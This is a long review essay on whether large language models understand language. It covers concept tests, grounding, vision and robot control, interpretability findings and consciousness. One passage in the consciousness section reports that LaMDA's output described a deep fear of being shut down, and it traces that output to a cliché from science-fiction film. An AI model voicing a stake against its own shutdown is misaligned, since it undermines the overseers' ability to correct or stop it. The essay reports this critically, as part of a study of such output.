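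These failures don't all point to a missing concept. Rhyme depends on sound, and a model that receives words as tokens may know what a rhyme is but not how a particular word is pronounced. Its lack of hearing would then explain the failures with rhyme, but not those in game theory. The examples of psychological biases came from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were overreacting, and experts may reasonably disagree about some of them.

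Mancoridis and colleagues treat a good definition as a keystone, which they define as a test that a person can pass only if they can use the concept. A more basic objection is that students often recite a definition correctly and then misapply it. If people who could define "sunk cost fallacy" also misjudged a quarter of the Reddit posts, the models' errors would look much less strange. GPT-4o's rhyme is harder to explain this way, because a person who could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the mistake would normally have avoided it.

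None of the 32 concepts was physical. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, made a similar comparison with 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recognised at least 95% of the concepts from definitions that left out the concept's name, and human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions the models wrote.

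The researchers then turned the same concepts into drawings on a grid of coloured squares. Each question in their test, PhysiCo, showed three before-and-after pairs of grids and asked which of four concepts they illustrated. A pair for gravity might show an apple falling from a tree, or a shape following the curved path of a thrown ball. For another set of questions, annotators matched physical concepts to abstract puzzles that were not originally about physics.

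| Who answered | Drawings made to show a concept | Abstract puzzles matched to a concept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, shown images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o3-mini | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 could describe gravity as well as GPT-4 could, yet it did no better than chance on the drawings. The grounding argument predicts this pattern, since the model could give an explanation but could not recognise what it had explained.

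Yu and colleagues tested whether the models struggled because they were unused to grids, and concluded that the difficulty lay in the concepts. Showing GPT-4 solved examples of other concepts did not help, and neither did training two smaller models on large numbers of grids. GPT-4o also correctly described the objects and what had changed in 86.7% of 60 pairs of grids.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Every question has three pairs, so if GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would read all three correctly only about 65% of the time. One clear pair may be enough to identify the concept, but misreading could still account for part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1's method also seems to have been a problem. It looked for an exact rule that would turn each grid into the next, which suited the abstract puzzles but not the looser drawings of physical events. A person asked to identify gravity would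 be unlikely to try this, but a model that does may still have the concept.

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The designs remain useful because they compare how well a model explains a concept with how well it uses that concept. In the shelf example, a researcher could ask a model why the shelf fell, then give it a different shelf and ask where to add a bracket.

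### How consistent are people?

People are inconsistent in their everyday reasoning too, although critics often treat inconsistent answers as a sign that a model doesn't understand. Collier and colleagues' participants were well educated, yet at least 80% of them agreed on the answers to only 228 of the 320 questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people's everyday reasoning with that of LLMs. In one question, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the reader has to say where Chicago now is in relation to Ali. When the researchers let people retry questions they had got wrong, people's first and second answers were only moderately consistent. Some of the mistakes were evidently slips, which wouldn't show that a person lacks the concept of turning right.

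Models can also be more consistent than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded questions about values, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models always gave the same answer. It would be odd to conclude that those models understood the questions better. A model could likewise give the same wrong answer about a shelf however someone phrased the question.

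Resemblance to people is also not always the right standard. *CogGym* (2026), which repeats published psychology experiments with models, finds that the models' judgments are overconfident and less varied than people's, so they do judge uncertain cases differently. But a model would resemble people less because it knew more physics if it correctly answered a question that most people get wrong, such as what path a ball takes when cut loose from a pendulum.

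The kind of mistake a model makes is therefore better evidence than the number of mistakes. A tired person may forget which way Ali turned, but will not say that a car stops a missing wheel from running. That answer suggests that the model has linked the words without grasping which thing acts on the other. Correct answers are also more convincing when the model keeps giving them after changes such as reversing the cause and effect or replacing the objects, because a method that still works after such changes must track much of what a person knows from the naive physics of shelves and wheels.

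## Do images and robot bodies supply the missing grounding?

Sceptics first made the grounding argument against systems that had only text. The leading models of late 2026 also learn from images, and engineers have connected them to robots, so it is no longer clear that they have no experience of the physical world. Sceptics must either accept that these models have some grounding or explain why images and robot bodies don't provide it.

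### How a language model reads a picture

An LLM computes with vectors, so a picture has to become a series of vectors too. In a common design, a program cuts the picture into small squares. A picture 224 dots wide and 224 high, cut into squares 14 dots across, gives 256 of them. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each square into a vector v that also reflects the squares around it. A further layer converts v into a vector h of the kind the LLM uses for words:

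h = W · v + b

Training sets the numbers in W and b, for example by having the LLM predict captions for many pictures. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024), a test of models that take in video, describes how developers often join an encoder and an LLM that they have already trained separately. The new layer then works as an adapter.

An LLM receives a photograph of a shelf as a series of vectors in the same format as the word "shelf". A critic can therefore repeat Searle's reply about the robot and call the camera one more source of symbols.

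The number that identifies the token "shelf" is arbitrary. A developer could swap it with the number for "soup" before training, and the finished model would work just as well. The numbers in a photograph, by contrast, depend on the light that the shelf reflected. A darker shelf gives lower numbers, and two similar shelves give similar numbers before the model has learned anything. This is close to what Harnad meant by an iconic representation. Turning a scene into a code doesn't necessarily remove its meaning, since the optic nerve also delivers a code and people can still see shelves. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that whether the model's vectors are about the shelf or only about patterns of pixels depends on what training selected them to do.

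A camera also adds little if the model doesn't use what it shows. Xie and Alanwar showed six models a marker on a ruled line, along with a sentence that put the marker in a slightly different place. The models relied more on the picture when it was sharper, but between 39% and 78% of their answers copied the middle of the range given in the sentence. The models relied on pictures more when these conflicted with general knowledge instead. Shown a purple banana or other objects recoloured in the same way, they named the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. All six were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the leading models.

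### A ladder of experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, distinguished five levels of experience that a language learner might have. They illustrated the first four by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana.

| Level | What the learner has | What it could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small, edited collection of text | All three are things that someone can hold |
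| 2 | The text of the internet | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3 | Sights and sounds as well | How easily each one squashes, but not how much force it takes |
| 4 | The ability to act | An orange handles like a baseball, but squashes and peels like a banana |
| 5 | A place among other people | "Don't be a fool!" may hurt someone who once struggled at school |

Bisk and colleagues concluded that nobody can learn language alone, from television or from the radio, which for them included the internet.

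Some of their examples are out of date. They expected that a system trained on video, having never thrown anything, would fail when asked whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. A current chatbot can compare the weight, stiffness and lift of the two plates, since people who have thrown things have written about it. But a learner that can throw the plates could find the answer by trying both, even if nobody had recorded it.

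Bisk and colleagues also proposed that a learner has not reached the third level if it could do its task without perception. Many tests of image models do not require perception in this sense. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which three models took twelve such tests, and many of the answers stayed the same even when the pictures were severely or totally blurred.

The fifth level is harder to judge. Feedback training gives a chatbot very limited social experience, because people's reactions to its words change how it later behaves. Bisk and colleagues wanted much more, namely a lasting participant that learns from its own conversations and needs other people's cooperation to reach its goals.

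### Is language too thin a source?

In their 2022 essay, Browning and LeCun argued that language carries only a small part of what people know. They thought most knowledge is of things like how a room looks or how to handle a tool, and that a sentence is a brief summary for someone who already has that knowledge. A system trained on language alone would therefore have only a shallow understanding, however much text it was given.

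The figures that Xie and Alanwar collect seem to support this. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while the senses deliver around a billion. But much of what the senses deliver, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is useless for understanding anything. People born blind lack one of the richest senses and still understand most of what sighted people say. A large model's training text also contains a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many words as the 30 million to 400 million that a person takes in by the age of 20.

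LeCun's alternative was to build world models, systems that learn by predicting how a scene will change. Predicting every dot of a video would waste effort on the leaves. In the design he favours, an encoder E turns both the visible part of a video, x, and a hidden part, y, into vectors. A predictor P then guesses the second vector from the first, and training reduces the error:

error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

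The encoder can leave out unpredictable details. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same vector, so developers have to add safeguards against this.

Xie and Alanwar describe V-JEPA 2, a system of this kind that first learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, it could control robot arms in two laboratories. It picked up and placed objects successfully 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object, without practice on those tasks.

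This shows that a network can learn a good deal about objects without language, but not that it couldn't learn the same things from text, which the claim about thinness requires. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video, so it is poor evidence that a learner needs a body of its own.

### What pictures add to words

A neural network can begin to connect words with things from very little experience. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained one on 61 hours of recordings from a camera worn on one child's head. The network learned to give similar vectors to a video frame and the words spoken at about the same time, and different vectors to frames and words that did not occur together. Given a word such as "ball", it chose the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognised some objects in unfamiliar pictures, though much less reliably.

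The recordings were easier to learn from than a random collection of pictures and sentences would have been, because the child had chosen where to look and adults had often talked about what he was looking at. The main test covered only 22 categories, mostly ordinary objects, and a network that picks out a ball may have learned nothing about what balls do. But the result makes it hard to argue that connecting common nouns with the appearance of the things they name requires either inborn knowledge of language or a huge amount of data.

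Pictures seem to make less difference to a model trained on a lot of text. In 2024, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained language models with and without pictures on different amounts of text. Pictures helped the models learn word meanings more efficiently, but almost only when there was little text, and the information in surrounding words sometimes cancelled out the benefit. The researchers noted that the limited benefit might reflect poor methods of combining pictures with text. Xu and colleagues' ratings suggest that pictures may still help with features related to vision.

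### Watching things fall

If seeing teaches naive physics, a model that takes in video should detect when a ball passes through a wall. GRASP tests this with simulated scenes based on experiments with infants. In one, a ball rolls behind a screen towards a barrier and reappears on the barrier's far side, which should be impossible. The 16 tests cover eight ideas, including gravity, support and solidity, and each test has 128 videos of possible events and 128 of impossible ones.

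People were right about 80% of the time, but none of the seven model versions did better than chance (50%). Jassim and colleagues had also given the models much easier questions. The models could often name the colour of a ball but not the direction in which it was rolling, which they would need to see to notice that its path was impossible.

The researchers then replaced the videos with written descriptions. GPT-4 got 75% right, while the video models they could test this way still scored between 50% and 54%. The video models were much smaller, and GPT-4 had also trained on images, so this gap doesn't show that text teaches physics better than video.

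Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta got a very different result in 2025 with an earlier version of V-JEPA. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted it as correct when its prediction error was larger for the impossible one. It was right 98% of the time on one standard test, while the multimodal LLMs they compared it with were close to chance. Most systems then scored only about 50% on IntPhys 2, a harder test from Meta that people found easy.

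These comparisons are at least a year old, and the LLMs in them were much weaker than current ones. The comparisons also measured different things, since V-JEPA only needed a higher prediction error on one video than on the other, while an LLM had to state its judgment in words.

### Language models with hands

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes.

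GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real objects are harder than simulated ones, because a simulation simplifies how things bend, slip and stick. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done. It also improved at pulling a towel to bring a distant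 toy within reach and at tilting a tray to roll a ball into a bowl. Both of these tasks require a model to work out what one object will do to another, as a listener does with the shelf and the books.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks general LLMs first and second at robot control, ahead of systems built for that purpose. It also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

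How much of a robot's skill comes from the LLM depends on how the two are connected. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained to move the robot. In the second setup, the LLM decides what to do and the controller produces the movements.

Google DeepMind divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns images and instructions into movements. In a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that one model kept track of the job while the other moved the arms and hands, and that the success rate was 96%. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number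 of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line.

The robot had also trained for this job. The head of the company that makes it, quoted in 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), attributed much of the improvement to a few weeks of additional training. For other tasks, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

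### Is a body necessary, or only grounding?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence strictly needed only perception and action. More recently, in an article quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, he said that language had nothing to do with the hard problems of robotics. The success of general LLMs at controlling robots is hard to reconcile with that claim, though they have done least well at dishes and laundry, where fine control matters most.

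If understanding requires a body, it doesn't seem to require a particular one. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that robots could perform tasks that only a differently built robot had practised. A sense of force may not be essential either. One company's robots learned to insert a key and spread peanut butter with cameras alone. A designer of robot tests, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had expected both tasks to require force sensing.

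*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* defends a middle position. It defines grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. The paper argues that a program that only predicts text cannot have goals without grounding, because it has no reason to prefer one state of affairs to another. To understand causes, it must also act and see what changes. But grounding and action are both possible on a computer, without a body. The paper imagines an agent that must earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. The agent could sell software, compare what each product earned and change its plans.

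The paper's idea of grounding is broad enough to include human feedback on a chatbot's answers. If that counts, most current chatbots already have some grounding, and the position is no longer much of an objection to them. The claim that learning about causes requires interaction is also too strong, because people learn from books that smoking causes cancer. On naive physics, the paper mainly argues that intelligence doesn't need it, though it concedes that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. But physical intuition is harder to set aside if the question is whether a model understands why the shelf fell.

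Chalmers, like Piantadosi and Hill, offers reasons to think that neither a body nor perception is necessary, at least for much of what people understand. The best evidence for this would be a text-only model as capable as the leading models of 2026. Researchers could then see which questions about shelves it got wrong. The leading models can't provide that evidence because, as *Robot-Use Agents* points out, they are still called "language models" but no longer work only with language.

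### What a successful robot shows about words

A robot can do what someone asked without understanding the request. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model in simulated scenes where the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task. They then changed the instruction to name a different object that was also in view. The robot still did the old task, completing the new one in at most 1% of attempts. In scenes that allowed ten different tasks, the same type of model followed the changed instruction 97% of the time. Success is therefore evidence that a robot uses the words of a request only if different words lead to different actions. The humanoid test partly meets this condition, because the melody, the chess puzzle and the height of the target shelf changed from scene to scene.

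A robot's failure to put a plate in a rack also doesn't show that the model controlling it lacks the concept of a rack. The robot may just have poor motor control, like a person with unsteady hands who drops a plate while knowing exactly where it belongs.

Even with these cautions, the results count against the idea that training on text teaches a model only relations among words. If that were so, a model trained mostly on text should have had to learn about boxes and shelves almost from scratch once it had a body, and five practice runs would hardly have been enough. Its earlier training evidently helped it deal with objects. However, nobody has separated the contribution of text from that of images, so the results can't show that most of this help came from text.

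They also create a difficulty for Harnad, who requires that a system be able to recognise and handle the things its words name. A model that can find a box, pick it up and put it on a shelf when asked meets that requirement for at least a few words. By his own group's count, a few hundred well-chosen words could be enough to learn the rest from definitions. Harnad can reply that the models have not mastered that many, or that they learned the definitions before they encountered the objects, when he thinks the objects should come first. But the argument from the dictionary requires only that the learner have, in either order, the definitions and enough words whose meaning comes from something other than definitions.

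## Is understanding one thing, and must it be conscious?

Two people can watch a robot put a box on a shelf when asked to, agree about everything it did, and still disagree about whether it understood the request. Often they mean different things by "understand". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids such disputes by dropping the word. Other researchers have kept the word and tried to separate its meanings.

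### A list of measurements and an equation

Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements and gets 83% of a set of test questions right. EQUATION uses a formula from Newton's physics:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76% right.

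People who equate understanding with test scores would say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while those who care about what is inside a program would choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. EQUATION can also answer questions that are missing from LOOK-UP's list. If the list has entries for two and three seconds but nothing in between, only EQUATION can calculate how far an object falls in two and a half seconds, which is about 31 metres.

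Chen and colleagues describe two main accounts of understanding, one based on internal models and the other on abilities. Either account can include further conditions about the system's history or experience. The table applies them to the collapsed shelf.

| What understanding depends on | What would count in a model's favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An internal model | Its activations represent loads, shelves and support, and how these affect one another | Deciding which internal properties matter, and detecting them reliably |
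| An ability | It can work out what would have happened with half the books | Inferring a general ability from a limited number of tests |
| The right history (extra condition) | Real shelves shaped what it learned, perhaps through people who wrote about them | Deciding how direct the connection must be |
| Experience (extra condition) | It has felt something relevant, such as weight | Nobody has an accepted way to measure experience |

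On the ability account, understanding may consist entirely of doing well on varied tests. On the other accounts, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding. The grounding argument also requires a certain history or experience, so critics can't refute it with test scores alone. But its defenders can't assume that a model without the right history will fail the tests.

The question "Do LLMs understand language?" is also vague about what is supposed to understand. It could mean LLMs in general, one trained model, a model with internet access, or a model and its user together. Chen and colleagues, who don't choose among the accounts, point out a weakness in judging understanding by internal models alone. If someone kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation, people would hesitate to say the person understood it, even if researchers found the law encoded in the person's brain.

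### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for internal structures that affect what a model does. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. The mechanism is a feature, which is a direction in the space of a model's activations. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet activates for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and its strongest activations occur only for that bridge. When researchers amplified this feature enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

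State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to represent facts. In some layers of an LLM, one active feature can activate others, so the bridge feature can activate a feature for being in San Francisco. The network trained on Othello moves shows that a model can also keep track of facts that change. Simple probes could read the state of the board from the network almost perfectly once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. But near the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on the board and more on rules of thumb.

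Principled understanding connects many facts through a single rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network's "clock" had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 came to 126 minus 113, or 13.

The network trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but still got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking".

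Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle plus 60, and 60 degrees is the angle for 2. The network combined the angles using standard formulas from trigonometry, then gave each possible answer c a score of roughly this form:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(360° × k × (a + b − c) / P)

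Here a and b are the numbers to add, P is the size of the clock, and k is how many times the numbers go round the circle. The sum runs over several values of k because one circle is not precise enough. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, two circles give these scores:

| Possible answer | Numbers go round once | Numbers go round four times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.37 |
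| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With only the slow circle, 3 scores almost as well as the right answer, 2. The fast circle rules out 3 but doesn't separate 2 from 5. Only 2 gets the top score on both circles. Nanda's network used five circles.

The training also penalised large parameters, and one general method incurred a smaller penalty than thousands of memorised sums. The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that the general method had formed before accuracy jumped, and that the jump came as the memorised sums faded.

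Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for understanding a principle, because it unifies many facts and extends to new ones. But a pocket calculator also applies a general rule to new sums, and few people think it understands addition. The network differs in its history, because it learned its rule from examples. It also had no contact with clocks or things to count, so Harnad would call its symbols ungrounded. The experiment is better evidence against the claim that learning to predict the next token can produce only surface statistics than it is for understanding.

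### Many mechanisms at once

Large models rarely rely on a single circuit. When one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models added 36 and 59, one mechanism estimated the total at about 92 while others computed its final digits, and together they produced 95. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that linked Jordan with basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text to crude shortcuts to general rules.

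A poor mechanism in a model can override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. Yet models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits, because the odd content activates other mechanisms that outweigh the circuit.

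This may help explain Potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misuses it, because the definition and the use could come from different mechanisms. It also means that a correct answer doesn't show whether the model understood or took a shortcut.

People also use shortcuts, and they too misjudge an argument's logic when its content is implausible. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. Models that reason at length before they answer can also correct a first guess, so the difference between people and models may be one of degree.

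### Understanding as a useful description

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, think that critics who deny LLMs "real" understanding rarely explain what it is. Nobody can observe another person's understanding directly. If a native speaker secretly took over from the man in the Chinese room, the people outside would see the same answers.

People credit one another with beliefs and desires because this helps them predict behaviour. Someone who sees a woman running towards a bus stop assumes she wants to catch the bus and expects her to wave to the driver. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Van Dijk and colleagues argue that it can be just as reasonable to say that a chatbot knows something or has confused two things, if this helps a user decide what to type next. Physics works better than the intentional stance for landing a rover on Mars. Scientists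 may also have good reason to avoid mental terms for LLMs, because their descriptions have to fit with other theories, such as those that link mental states to the brain.

Van Dijk and colleagues claim only that people can be justified in describing a system this way. Unlike interpretationists, they don't claim that the system really has beliefs. But a description that helps with one task may mislead with another. Someone who concluded that GPT-4o understood rhyme because it could explain a rhyme scheme would have expected it to rhyme, and would sometimes have been wrong. By the pragmatic test, people should therefore credit a model with understanding some subjects and not others.

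The claim that mental states are inaccessible is also more convincing for feelings than for the structures that Beckmann and Queloz describe, which researchers can record and change. Van Dijk and colleagues do not object to such research, but they regard it as belonging to a different level of explanation.

### Does understanding have to feel like something?

Havlík reads Searle as saying that understanding requires both a connection between language and the world and an awareness that one understands. On this reading, the man in the Chinese room lacks that awareness.

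Harnad distinguishes what a system can do with language from what it feels like to understand something, such as that the cat is on the mat. He thinks GPT-4 has an astounding amount of the ability but none of the feeling. He takes the Chinese room to show that any program that only handles text would lack the feeling.

But Harnad admits that he can't explain what the feeling is for, since it might be possible to explain everything people can do without it. In that case, no test of ability could reveal whether a system had felt understanding. Better model performance couldn't refute a sceptic who requires that feeling, but the sceptic would also have no grounds for predicting what better models will fail to do.

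Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, start from phenomenology, the study of lived experience. A speaker often begins a sentence knowing only vaguely where it is going. The first words open up some continuations and rule out others, and the rest come without a conscious search. Durt and colleagues compare language to a glove that many moving hands have shaped and that now guides each new hand. In this comparison, an LLM is an empty glove that has learned its movements from text.

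Durt and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question from a survey about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. Its output described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. They also discuss Google's LaMDA, whose output described a deep fear of being shut down. They trace LaMDA's output to an old cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer pleads with an astronaut.

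These cases show that a system can talk convincingly about experiences it doesn't have. They are weaker evidence about understanding, because a system could understand the survey question and still make up the answer. Durt and colleagues think that patterns in human language explain an LLM's output better than understanding does. But both explanations could be true, because if Beckmann and Queloz are right, a model may reproduce some of those patterns by representing how things are connected.

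Havlík separates understanding language from being aware of understanding it. Someone who hears the word "cat" knows at once what it means, without noticing the connections with other words that, in Havlík's view, give it that meaning. The brain processes these connections unconsciously, and he thinks an LLM's hidden layers do something similar. He also cites Dennett and Søgaard, who hold that people sometimes understand language unconsciously.

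A defender of Searle can reply that all these people are conscious. The examples show that understanding doesn't need a feeling every time, but they don't show that something that never felt anything could understand. The feeling is also a poor guide, since people often think they understand how a flush toilet works until they try to explain it. So feeling isn't enough for understanding, though the capacity to feel might still be necessary.

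Experience seems to matter more for some subjects than for others. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the daughter hasn't experienced love, not that she misuses the word. But Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be a way to gain understanding rather than a part of it. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form a good internal model of love, but the understanding would still consist of the model, so a system that acquired the same model in another way would understand love too. The case for requiring experience is even weaker in the shelf example, where a listener mostly has to grasp what loads do to shelves.

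### Can an irrational system think?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, reach a sceptical conclusion without relying on feeling. Thinking and understanding aren't the same, but it would be odd to say that a system understood an explanation if it couldn't think at all. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

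Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain the reasoning behind the premises. A rational thinker mostly draws conclusions that its evidence supports. According to Stoljar and Zhang, ChatGPT's evidence would only ever be about which words tend to follow which. If it drew a conclusion about the city of Paris from facts about the word "Paris", it would be confusing words with things.

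Gottlieb and colleagues reject premise 1. They argue that a student who makes an invalid inference in a maths assignment has still made an inference, and that making inferences is a kind of thinking, so an irrational system would be a thinker. This is convincing for ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang have in mind a system whose beliefs never support one another. A teacher would have little reason to think a student was making inferences if none of the student's conclusions ever followed from anything.

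Premise 2 is easier to dispute. People usually write "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because Paris is the capital, so the pattern in the text is evidence about France as well as about words. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that ChatGPT would also need some reason to trust the writers. But if a model has internal states about cities and bridges, its evidence isn't limited to words.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if LLMs think, they only associate, as when a person thinks of salt and then of pepper. Such thinking would be neither rational nor irrational, and the researchers assume it could happen without consciousness. The circuit that follows the form of an argument is some evidence against this view, because it responds to how the terms are arranged rather than to what they are. The mistakes about apples and institutions look much more like association, so a model may well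 both associate and follow the form of an argument.

### What follows for moral status

If understanding requires feeling, anyone trying to build a machine that understands is trying to build one that feels. Chen and colleagues note that this raises the question of what people would owe such a machine. On the accounts based on internal models or abilities, a machine could understand language without feeling anything, so evidence that it understood would not be evidence that it could suffer.

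A being can also feel without understanding language. A pig can suffer, for example, though it can't follow a conversation. So even a conclusive argument that LLMs understand nothing would not show that they lack feeling. Harnad, in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026), is as confident that most animals feel as he is that LLMs don't, and he favours precaution where feeling is uncertain.

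Harnad says that his confidence about LLMs comes from empathy rather than argument. He admits that empathy is fallible, recalling that as a boy he kept his sweet wrappers in a drawer because he couldn't bear to treat them as rubbish. He also points out that, until now, people had only met other people who could hold a conversation, so evolution gave them no protection against being fooled by a machine that can. Claude, one of the two chatbots he was writing to, objected that his empathy must then be unreliable about chatbots too. Harnad replied that LLMs work from "crib notes" taken from people who did have feelings, and that this explains their output better than the idea that anything matters to them. This is a good reason not to treat an LLM's talk of feelings as evidence that it has them, but it doesn't show that the LLM has none.
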